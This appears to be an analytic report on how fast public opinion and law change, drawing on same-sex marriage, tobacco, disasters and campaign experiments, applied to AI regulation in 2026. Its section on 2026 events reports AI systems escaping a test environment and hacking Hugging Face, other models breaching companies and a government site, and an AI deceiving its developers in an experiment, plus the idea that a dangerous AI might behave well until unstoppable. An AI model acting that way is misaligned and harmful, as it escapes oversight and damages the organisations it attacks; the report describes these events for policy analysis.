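Support for same-sex marriage rose more than any other attitude Rosenfeld tracked in the General Social Survey. It rose by an average of 1.76 points a year, about seven times the median speed. Even at that rate, support would grow by only about nine points in five years. Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025) reports that support was 27% in 1996 and 42% in 2004, passed half for the first time in 2011 and reached 61% in 2016. It peaked at 71% in 2022.

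Kranjac and Wagmiller tried to separate people who changed their minds from younger people replacing older ones. They studied a related attitude, because the survey began asking about marriage only in 1988. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, counted the people who said that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all", a share that rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. They fitted an equation of this form:

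acceptance = a + b × (survey year) + c × (birth year)

The coefficient b is the yearly change in opinion among people born in the same year, so multiplying it by the length of the period estimates the effect of people changing their minds. The coefficient c is the difference in opinion between people born one year apart, so multiplying it by the rise in the population's average birth year estimates the effect of generational replacement.

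| Period | Effect of people changing their minds | Effect of generational replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 points | +4.8 points |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 points | +4.9 points |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 points | +8.2 points |

Before 1991, younger, more tolerant people were entering the population while everyone else became slightly less tolerant, and the two effects cancelled out. After that, generational replacement continued to add roughly half a point a year, and most of the acceleration came from people changing their minds. The method can't separate the effect of ageing from these two, so the exact split is uncertain. But replacement alone could not have produced a majority by 2011.

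Rosenfeld gives two main explanations for why so many people changed their minds. The first is that gay and lesbian Americans came out to people they knew. The share of adults with a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance rose from 23% in 1985 to 67% in 2008, and support for same-sex marriage followed a similar path about 17 years later. The second is that Bill Clinton spoke in favour of gay rights during the 1992 presidential campaign. The share calling gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77% in 1991 to 66% in 1993, and people of all generations shifted together. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Clinton caused the change. Money doesn't explain it, since in the early 1990s the leading groups opposed to gay rights raised more than ten times as much as the leading groups in favour.

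Public attitudes were the main source of delay in legalizing same-sex marriage, though courts made much of the legal change. Massachusetts's highest court ordered the state to allow same-sex marriage in 2003, when most Americans were opposed. Advocates then had to stop legislators from overturning the ruling, partly by introducing them to married same-sex couples from their own districts. Elsewhere the public was the obstacle, and by 2008 supporters had lost nearly three dozen state referendums. In the 2004 exit poll, 22% of voters chose "moral values" as the issue that mattered most to them, but that phrase covered much besides marriage, so it is hard to judge how much same-sex marriage itself mattered to voters. The Supreme Court extended the right to marry to the whole country in 2015, about four years after supporters first became a majority.

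Some of the gain has since disappeared. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) puts support for same-sex marriage at 65% in May 2026. Support among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 37%, which is back to its 2015 level, but the law has not changed. The Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to its ruling in 2025, according to Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026).

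### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Comparisons with AI usually start from when an issue first appears. Most Americans already favour AI rules, so the time from majority support to national law is more relevant.

| Attitude | When most Americans held it | National measure | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes lung cancer | 1963 | Warning labels, 1965 | 2 |
| Smoking causes lung cancer | 1963 | Broadcast advertising ban, 1970 | 7 |
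| Smoking causes lung cancer | 1963 | FDA regulation, 2009 | 46 |
| Human activity is the main cause of global warming | 2001 or earlier | Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | 21 or more |
| Same-sex couples should be able to marry | 2011 | Supreme Court ruling, 2015 | 4 |

The dates are rough, and believing that smoking is dangerous is different from wanting a law against it. Still, the delays vary too much to support the claim that public opinion holds up policy for a standard period of decades. The tobacco case also offers little encouragement to advocates of strict AI rules, because the measure that followed within two years of most people accepting the danger was only a printed warning.

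AI differs from tobacco and climate in ways that should make rules easier to pass. Requiring AI companies to test their models before release doesn't force the public to give up an addiction or replace a boiler. A majority of frequent AI users want more regulation, whereas only 28% of smokers supported the Tobacco Control Act. However, pollsters asked the AI users about regulation in general and the smokers about a particular law. A rule that made popular AI tools worse or more expensive might turn their users against it.

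The present majority for more AI regulation may be unreliable, because people give up nothing by telling a pollster they want it, and an industry with a lot to lose can spend years telling voters how a rule would hurt them. Even after 45 years of public argument about smoking, support for the Tobacco Control Act was 70% when its advocates described it and 46% when Gallup asked about the government's new powers. People have had much less time to think about AI, so their answers may depend even more on who words the question.

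In 2001 a small majority of Republicans blamed human activity for global warming, but that majority did not last. Republican support for AI regulation could fall in the same way. In Navigator's October poll, 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation, but many of them might change their minds if Republican leaders made opposition to AI rules part of the party's identity.

How soon that could happen depends on the precedent. Republican belief in human-caused warming fell by 24 points over 25 years, a pace that would hardly matter before 2030. Republican support for same-sex marriage fell by 18 points in four years. At that pace, the 61% would fall to about 52% in late 2028 and 43% in late 2030. The national majority would probably survive even then, since overall support for same-sex marriage fell by only six points. Short timelines thus give advocates one advantage, because attitudes change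 slowly and opponents would have little time to reverse them. Salience can still fall quickly. Strong worry about climate rose by 15 points between 2004 and 2007, then fell by 13 points by 2010.

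## When have public attention and law moved quickly?

Governments have sometimes passed major laws within months of a shocking event. They acted fastest when someone had already drafted the law, or when they could revive an old one. Other shocks drew just as much public attention but led to no national law for years.

| Case | Trigger | What governments did | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, US | Newspaper report on the drug, July 15, 1962 | Drug amendments, October 10, 1962 | 3 months |
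| Pollution, US | Santa Barbara oil spill, January 28, 1969 | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Clean Air Act, December 1970 | 23 months |
| Nuclear freeze, US | Call for a US–Soviet halt to new nuclear weapons, 1980 | House voted for a freeze in May 1983, Senate rejected one that October | No law |
| Genetically modified (GM) crops, European Union | First large shipments of GM soybeans, autumn 1996 | Five governments blocked new approvals, June 1999 | Under 3 years |
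| Nuclear power, Germany | Fukushima accident, March 11, 2011 | Parliament voted to close all reactors, June 30, 2011 | 16 weeks |
| Guns, US | Sandy Hook school shooting, December 14, 2012 | Senate blocked wider background checks, April 17, 2013 | No federal law until 2022 |

### Why change can be sudden

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explains sudden laws by what people were doing beforehand. Officials deal with problems, specialists develop proposals, and politics (elections, the public mood and who holds office) changes, usually with little connection between the three. A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing and the politics are favourable, and someone with a finished proposal can then offer it as the solution. Windows close quickly, so anyone who starts drafting after one opens will probably be too late.

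The thalidomide case is a good example of public attention and law moving quickly. Senator Estes Kefauver had investigated drug companies since 1959, mainly over high prices, and introduced a bill in 1961. By June 1962 other senators had greatly weakened it. In July the *Washington Post* reported how Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies abroad. President Kennedy then asked for a stronger law, and Congress passed one that autumn.

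The law's best-known rule required companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it. That rule would not have blocked thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. Kelsey had delayed its approval under safety rules from 1938. Congress passed much of the bill Kefauver had already prepared, without the parts on prices and patents that the industry most disliked. If an AI disaster made Congress willing to act quickly, it might likewise pass whichever bill was ready, even if that bill did little about the cause of the disaster.

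Anthony Downs, an economist, was more interested in how attention ends. *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes an issue-attention cycle with five stages:

1. Experts know about a problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. Events alarm the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem.
3. People learn what a solution would cost, and who would have to give something up.
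4. Interest declines, often because another issue has reached the second stage.
5. The problem gets little attention, though more than it did at the start.

Downs had American pollution in mind. In 1965, Gallup asked Americans which three problems on a list the government should attend to, and 17% chose air and water pollution. By 1970, 53% did. The second stage included the 1969 oil spill, a fire that same year on Ohio's polluted Cuyahoga River, and the first Earth Day in April 1970, which drew about 20 million people. That December, Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90% within about five years, before anyone knew how to do it. The third stage came when carmakers and drivers faced the cost, and Congress postponed the deadlines.

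But the EPA survived. Downs pointed out that agencies and programmes created during the second stage usually outlast the public's interest. So a law passed at the peak can matter for decades, even if voters forget about it within two years, as long as it sets up an organisation with staff and powers. AI may have been in the second stage in October 2026, when most voters had not yet heard what they might lose under strict rules.

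The third theory explains why an issue can stay quiet for years and then change suddenly. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. In their account, a small group of officials and industry specialists controls an issue while the public sees it favourably. Once the issue's public image worsens, opponents take it to a different forum, such as a court or another committee. New people get involved, which attracts more attention and damages the image further, until the old group loses control.

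European regulators had treated the approval of GM crops as a technical matter. In March 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. American GM soybeans arrived that autumn, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary ones. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against them, and from 1998 British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products, which required no legislation. By the time five environment ministers promised to block new approvals, the regulators had lost control of the issue. The EU approved no new GM crops until 2004.

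If Baumgartner and Jones are right, the average speed of past policy change is a poor guide to the next five years, because it combines many years of almost no change with a few years in which nearly all the change happened. But their theory is much better at explaining a sudden change afterwards than at predicting when the next one will come.

### What the fast cases have in common

In most of the successful cases, people could see a harm, a proposal was ready and an organised group was pushing for it. Germany had all three in 2011. People saw the Fukushima nuclear accident on television. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, although Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had weakened that law months before the accident by letting reactors run for longer. The country had also had a strong anti-nuclear movement since the 1970s. Merkel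 suspended the extensions three days after the earthquake, and parliament then voted 513 to 79 to close the reactors.

Britain and France saw the same pictures of the Fukushima accident as Germany but kept their nuclear programmes. The accident can't explain that difference, so much of the explanation must lie in what Germany already had, such as its anti-nuclear movement and the 2002 phase-out law.

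Law can move quickly even when the technology itself has caused no visible harm. Nobody had shown that GM food had made anyone ill when the five governments acted, and the earlier beef scandal seems to have had the effect that a GM food disaster would have had. The three features together don't guarantee quick action either. After a gunman killed 20 young children and six adults at Sandy Hook, around nine in ten Americans told pollsters that they supported background checks on all gun sales, two senators from different parties had a proposal, and organised groups backed it. The proposal got 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. New York and Connecticut tightened their gun laws within four months of the shooting, but Congress passed no significant gun law until June 2022, a month after another school shooting.

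The nuclear freeze campaign won wide public attention without a disaster to prompt it. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote the call that launched the campaign in 1980. In June 1982 perhaps a million people marched in New York, and that autumn voters backed the freeze in most of the states that held a referendum on it. About 70% of Americans supported it, but President Reagan opposed it and his party controlled the Senate. In 1987 Reagan signed a treaty that scrapped an entire class of missiles, though historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves.

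Any list of fast laws misleads because its compiler starts from the laws and works backwards, which leaves out the events that led to no law. Suppose 100 alarming events occur, 60 of them cause visible harm, and five of those 60 lead to a law, while the other 40 events lead to none. Someone who studied only the five would see visible harm in every case and might conclude that it is very effective at producing laws, even though 55 of the 60 harmful events produced none.

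A better method is to collect events regardless of what followed. The political scientist Thomas Birkland came closer to this in *After Disaster* (1997), which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress discussed how to prevent future damage more after earthquakes than after hurricanes. Birkland's explanation is that seismologists and engineers had organised around earthquake safety, while no comparable group existed for hurricanes. This comparison is better evidence for the value of an organised group than success stories alone.

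### What came before the rise in 2026

A run of alarming news came before and during the ten-point rise in AI's salience between August and October 2026. In April, Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. The research group Epoch AI later examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear whether the model had become better at finding them.

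On July 21, OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had broken into the servers of Hugging Face. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the system was supposed to be in an isolated test environment, where OpenAI had reduced the system's safeguards. It got out, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and reported on July 30 that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case a week later.

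Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and warned on X about unsafe AI development (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that the post got more than 100 million views within days, and credits it with leading three senators who had disagreed about AI to support the same bill.

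Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most powerful models. He warned that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet, possibly within six months. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The essay's most concrete request was a modest one, that leading companies give outside evaluators office space, access badges and company laptops so that they could monitor safety practices, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

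More disclosures followed in September. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics website. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that attention surged in the days after Coxon's post and grew further when the executives spoke. But Navigator Research's four readings are too sparse to show whether these events caused the rise in salience. Navigator published the September reading, 16%, on September 17, so some or all of the interviews may have taken place before Coxon resigned. If all of them did, half of the ten-point rise had nothing to do with the resignation or the executives.

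Concern about data centres, especially their effect on electricity bills, may be an alternative explanation for why some voters added AI to their top five issues in September 2026. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, reports that the share of Americans opposed to a data centre in their own community rose from 32% in December 2025 to 58% in September 2026. Their main concerns were electricity bills and water. Over the same months, the share with a favourable opinion of AI itself fell from 49% to 42%, and the share with an unfavourable opinion rose from 41% to 51%. Opinion of AI was worse in rural areas, where companies are building many of the data centres, than in cities.

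Still, hostility to data centres had nine months to build, so it seems unlikely to explain on its own why AI's salience jumped by ten points in the last two months. The warnings and hacks probably account for a good part of that jump, and the midterm campaign may also have contributed. Daily polling on the same question through September could have made the causes much clearer, especially if people had also explained their choice.

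The effects of the individual events are even harder to separate. The executives spoke four days after Coxon did, when the public was already alarmed, and Berkowitz suggests they may have been trying to avoid a harsher crackdown by Congress. Their statements then made news too. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared them to slow down without waiting for the government, and said a refusal would prove the whole thing "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt.

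The pollution case is a reason not to give dramatic events too much credit for changes in public opinion. Opinion Research Corporation, which polled more often than Gallup, found that the share of Americans who called air pollution in their area serious rose from 28% in 1965 to 55% in 1968 and 69% in 1970. About two-thirds of the increase came before the oil spill and the river fire that people now remember as its causes.

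### Will a warning shot change minds?

The hacks of 2026 were weak warning shots. No one died, and the victims were mostly companies. Several hacks became public only months later. The OpenAI agent entered the Australian website on June 18, but Australians didn't learn of it until September 24, and Google disclosed its May hacks only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. People also disagreed about what had happened. Some critics blamed ordinary security lapses, and within a week of the Hugging Face announcement, Wilkins (2026) reported doubts about OpenAI's account in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*.

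It is unclear whether something more dramatic will happen in time. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online companion to AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this a hard question and says that humanity is unprepared to make full use of a warning shot anyway. In *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"*, researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, expect humans to lose control gradually. They say that some worrying behaviour already appears in products, where people often dismiss it as a glitch. An AI system capable of causing a catastrophe, and inclined to, might also have good reason to behave well until nobody could stop it.

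Holly Elmore, who founded the protest group PauseAI US, doubts that even a disaster would persuade people by itself. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, gives three conditions for a warning shot to work:

- It gives a person information that they already know would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action.
- They can recognise it quickly.
- It points to an appropriate next step.

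Elmore illustrates the problem with an imagined case in which an AI system kills several thousand intensive-care patients. The hospitals report the deaths separately, one blaming a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have moved on, and the next such story worries them less. Elmore also gives a real example. People working on AI safety used to agree that catching an AI deceiving its developers would be a reason to stop. When Anthropic's researchers observed something like this in an experiment, experts argued about whether it counted, and development did not stop.

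In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026), who runs the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, makes a similar argument about officials. Segerie claims that a crisis leads to regulation only if people are ready to notice it and turn it into specific rules. The evidence comes partly from Segerie's meetings with ministers' advisers after Anthropic announced Mythos. The announcement made the advisers more interested in cyberattacks, but not in losing control of AI, and some asked whether it was just hype. Segerie admits having an interest in the conclusion, since CeSIA does the kind of preparation the post recommends, and says that CeSIA responded to Mythos too slowly.

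The opposing view is that events will change public opinion, so years of advocacy beforehand add little. Its supporters can point to aviation, where much of the safety regime followed crashes, and to nuclear power after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Segerie concedes that Mythos, together with a meeting between Anthropic and the White House, may have done more to alert politicians to AI's cyber risks than all campaign groups combined. The events of 2026 give this view more support. Segerie still called the public apathetic in early July, but by October AI's salience had nearly doubled from its August level, far faster than ordinary campaigning could plausibly have raised it.

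*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* reports that its author used to assume some warning shot would alert politicians in time, but now doubts that a society with such a degraded information environment would notice it. The order of events in 2026 is also consistent with Elmore's argument. AI's salience was still low in August, after the Hugging Face hack. The larger gains came later, around the time that insiders were telling the public what such incidents might lead to, so the public may have needed someone to explain the hack's significance.

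Elmore's theory is difficult to test, because whenever an event fails to move people, the theory's defenders can say that nobody had prepared them. It also doesn't distinguish between preparing the public, which sometimes helps, and preparing a proposal, which matters in more of the historical cases. Thalidomide horrified Americans in July 1962 even though few of them had any theory of drug regulation, and what mattered was that Kefauver had a bill. Germany had both kinds of preparation. Decades of campaigning had taught people what a reactor accident would mean, and the government had an existing law to return to.

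Some readers of Elmore's post therefore suggested that advocates keep finished policy proposals in reserve, protect their credibility and get to know officials before an opportunity arises. Elmore agreed, but replied that advocates who haven't laid the groundwork can't expect the public to accept their account of an event. Segerie would also have advocates publicly predict what AI systems will do, so that they can point to those predictions when they come true.

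Part of Elmore's groundwork may already exist. Most Americans worry that AI could threaten human survival, so many would presumably see a serious incident as confirmation. What to do next is less obvious to them. A voter alarmed by a hack in September 2026 had no single bill to demand, unlike supporters of the nuclear freeze, who could state their demand in one sentence.

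## Can campaigns speed up opinion change?

Campaigns can speed up opinion change a little, but rarely enough to shift a whole country within a few years. In most experiments with traditional methods, a conversation or an advertisement changes the minds of zero to five people in a hundred, and the effect often fades. It is easier to persuade existing supporters to act. That helps campaigners for stricter AI rules, because most Americans already say they want more regulation.

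The histories of tobacco and same-sex marriage can't show how much campaigners contributed, because court rulings, news and politicians' speeches affected opinion at the same time. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly choose who gets a message, so if the groups are large, a later difference in opinion between those who got it and those who didn't is probably due to the message.

### Canvassing and advertising

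*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), the largest review of such experiments on American elections, is discouraging. It pooled 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, then added nine studies of door-to-door canvassing by the group Working America. The experiments measured which candidate or side people supported, not what they thought about an issue. The averages below come from the 40 earlier experiments and similar ones on primaries and ballot measures.

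| Type of vote | Timing | Average effect, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| General election | Contact in the last two months | +0.1 | −0.3 to +0.6 |
| General election | Earlier contact, measured immediately | +2.1 | −0.2 to +4.5 |
| General election | Earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to +1.4 |
| Primary election | Any | +4.5 | −1.4 to +10.4 |
| Ballot measure | Any | +3.2 | +1.4 to +5.0 |

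Late contact in a general election won about one vote for every 800 people, or one for every 175 on even the most optimistic reading of the data. Early contact seemed to win over about two people in a hundred, but the gain disappeared in the two studies that included a later follow-up. Only the result for ballot measures is clearly above zero. The estimate for primaries is higher but much less certain, because it is based on seven results that vary widely.

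Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference to party labels. In a general election, most people vote for their usual party, and by the last weeks they have already heard most of what they will remember. A ballot measure has no party's name beside it, so a leaflet or a conversation has more influence. AI regulation currently resembles a ballot measure, since about half of Americans agree with neither party on AI. Both campaigners and their opponents may therefore find people easier to persuade now than after the parties take opposing positions.

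Careful targeting can improve on these averages. Early in the 2016 campaign, Working America ran experiments to find out which kinds of voters its canvassers could persuade, then concentrated on those voters. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report in *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* that in one state this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition. Few campaigns can afford such experiments, and the experiments find persuadable groups only in some elections.

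Advertisements reach more people than canvassers do, but each advertisement has very little effect. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people. In 59 experiments over eight months, they showed some people campaign advertisements and others a car insurance advertisement, then surveyed everyone. A campaign advertisement changed a candidate's average rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one viewer in twenty moving by one point. It changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

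The results were similar for attacks and positive messages, for the primaries and the general election, and for Democrats, Republicans and independents. This is evidence against the idea that matching messages to audiences would make them far more effective. However, the experiments measured the effect of one more advertisement in an election already full of them, and people might respond more to messages about AI rules, which they have heard less about. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested online political advertisements with more than 1.1 million views and found a very small effect on how precincts voted. They also cite earlier evidence that such effects fade quickly.

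### Conversations that last

Deep canvassing is the main exception to rapid decay. The canvasser listens without judging, asks about the voter's experiences and exchanges personal stories with them. A 2014 study of the method in *Science* claimed that one short conversation could lastingly change views on gay marriage, but the journal retracted it after the first author admitted to falsifying details. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found the problems while trying to repeat the study, then ran their own trial, which supported the original idea (Retraction Watch, *Science advances incrementally*, 2016).

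Broockman and Kalla (2016) found in *Durably reducing transphobia* that a conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In their trial, 56 canvassers in South Florida visited 501 voters. PBS's *Brief, face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says* (2016) reported that about one voter in ten changed their attitude.

Larger trials found smaller effects. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes three experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the immigration experiment, arguments alone had no effect, while conversations that also included an exchange of stories improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) for at least four months.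 If attitudes follow a bell curve and half of people start on the favourable side, this shift would raise that share to about 53%. Others would become more favourable without changing sides.

Even a lasting effect of this size wouldn't change national opinion quickly, as a rough calculation shows. The United States has about 270 million adults. If three in every hundred conversations moved someone from one side of the issue to the other, canvassers would need about 90 million conversations to move one per cent of adults. A full-time canvasser who managed ten every working day would have about 2,500 a year, so the campaign would need 36,000 canvassers for a year to gain one percentage point, assuming that nothing faded and nobody campaigned on the other side.

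### Which AI messages make people act?

Many advocates think the message is the problem because warnings about human extinction put people off. The best test so far is a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements. In the trial, published in March 2026, people read about harms from AI, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. On an index of that willingness, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

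The index seems to give the strongest harm a score of 100 and scale the others to match. If so, it shows which harms motivate people more, but not how many more people would act. The trial also measured behaviour, and over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. But that total combines people who had read about different harms, so it doesn't show how much any message increased signing.

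A difference between messages in how many people actually signed would have to be large to be reliable. The lab planned for eight groups in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If the final trial also had eight, each contained about 430 people, and chance could easily produce a gap of five or six percentage points between two groups. The lab also warned in the proposal that messages that work in a controlled setting might not mobilise people in real life.

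Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the fullest case for talking about everyday harms. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. They showed the messages to 1,063 Americans in sets of four and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they didn't observe anyone doing either.

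This method ranks messages well because it forces people to choose, but someone who finds all 18 unconvincing still has to call one the most compelling. It also can't show whether the winning message changes anything, because there was no comparison group that saw no messages. People may also be poor judges of what would make them act. The focus groups gave reason to doubt the top theme, since participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

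Extinction was a weak message in both the British trial and the American survey, but the results for jobs differed. Jobs ranked first in the American survey, which didn't test an environmental message, and scored well below environmental damage in the British trial. The American survey's authors also have an interest in the answer, because two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI, and another works for a campaign agency.

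Seismic's *On the Razor's Edge* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It measured people's attitudes to AI and how important they considered it in June 2025, but didn't test what would change their minds. 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, but people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Seismic also divided the public into 20 groups and identified five whose members worried more about AI or their jobs and were more likely to take civic action. A campaign that needs volunteers could start with those five groups.

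Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction warnings are weak because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. But the nuclear freeze movement won mass support by warning of a danger at least as deadly. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in the 1980s knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities. That is plausible, but it implies that warnings of mass death can work once people can picture the danger.

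Their other evidence was that three years of prominent warnings had produced little public demand for regulation. They wrote this before AI's salience rose in 2026. Warnings about rogue AI may not have caused that rise, but the argument that such warnings cannot work is now weaker. Advocates also may not have to choose between the two kinds of message. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms.

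### Politicians as messengers

If people take their opinions from elite cues, the public positions of politicians they trust, the messenger may matter more than the message. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argues that most people have no fixed opinion on most issues. They hear arguments from politicians and the media, reject those they recognise as coming from the other side, and answer a pollster with whatever comes to mind first. People who follow politics closely tend to move in the same direction when leaders of both parties agree, and to split along party lines when the leaders disagree.

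In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people to test whether voters choose politicians for their policies or adopt the policies of politicians they have already chosen. During the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security (state pension) contributions in the stock market. If policy had driven votes, people who learned about the proposal and disliked it should have turned against Bush. Lenz found that people mostly kept their candidate and changed their view of the policy to match.

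Surveys like these can't completely rule out other explanations, but David Broockman and Daniel Butler (2017) found a similar effect in field experiments. They worked with American state legislators who sent constituents letters explaining their positions on particular issues. Recipients moved towards their legislator's position even when the letter gave hardly any reasons. This fits the finding by Brulle and colleagues that politicians' public positions helped drive worry about climate change.

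If elite cues are this strong, persuading politicians may be the quickest way to change public opinion, so campaigns don't really have to choose between lobbying politicians and persuading the public. If a campaigner convinces a Republican governor that AI companies need binding rules, and the governor says so in public, some of the governor's supporters may adopt the same view within days, without a canvasser visiting any of them. The slow part is convincing the governor, who may want to see some public support first.

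However, a cue works mainly on people who trust the person giving it. A Democratic senator who makes AI safety a personal cause may persuade Democrats, who already favour regulation, and give Republicans a reason to oppose it. In experiments by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), people who learned that the parties were far apart on an issue followed their own party even when the other party's argument was stronger. So who speaks first may matter a great deal. Support from leaders of both parties would do more to protect the present majority than enthusiastic support from one.

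Elite cues could also help turn vague support for regulation into support for a particular law. Few voters have an opinion about limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, so many will probably look to politicians they trust when the question comes up. It is less clear that cues make an issue more important to voters.

### Does conversational AI change the speed?

An AI system can hold millions of conversations at once, which removes the shortage of canvassers. It also seems to persuade people better than most campaign methods. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on about 77,000 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Conversations changed attitudes considerably more than written messages from the same models did. In a follow-up with one model, roughly two-fifths of the effect remained after a month.

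The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A campaign whose main asset is the trust of scientists would take a risk by using such a system, because opponents could publish the system's mistakes.

Getting people to act is different from changing what they say. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each person spent about seven minutes talking to an AI model about either a real petition or a neutral topic. The petitions covered causes such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. To count as having signed, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organisation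 behind the petition. Talking about the petition raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The most useful finding for AI governance is that attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't support the petition beforehand, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who already did. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. Helping people plan when and how they would act got more signatures, and combining all the strategies did best, raising signing by 23.7 points.

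Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between how much a version of the conversation changed attitudes and how much it changed signing. But they compared only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation in either direction. The contrast between supporters and non-supporters is better evidence that persuading and mobilising are different tasks.

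Participants were paid to talk to the AI, but a real campaign would have to find people willing to do it unpaid. Suppose a group invites the million supporters on its mailing list, and one in a hundred accepts. If the conversation raises the share who sign a petition by 16 percentage points, the average of the two experiments, the group gains 1,600 signatures. That is worthwhile at a few cents per conversation, but it is far from a mass movement. Signing a petition also takes only a minute, and the effect on harder tasks, such as attending a meeting or calling a legislator, may be smaller.

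Producing more and better-written campaign material doesn't solve the problem of attracting people. After the petition site Change.org gave its users an AI writing tool, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues studied 1.5 million petitions for *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025). They found that the tool changed how people wrote petitions but didn't make the petitions more successful, and in some cases made them less so.

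Opponents of regulation can use the same technology, and may have the advantage. Industry groups have large budgets for elections, and AI companies run assistants that people talk to every day, so they don't have to pay to reach them. A company that secretly instructed its assistant to argue against a safety bill would risk a scandal, but it could openly offer a chatbot that explains its objections. Most Americans already favour more AI regulation, so opponents also have more people to win over than supporters do. If AI speeds up attitude change, it may therefore weaken that majority sooner than it strengthens it.

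### What could campaigns change in two years?

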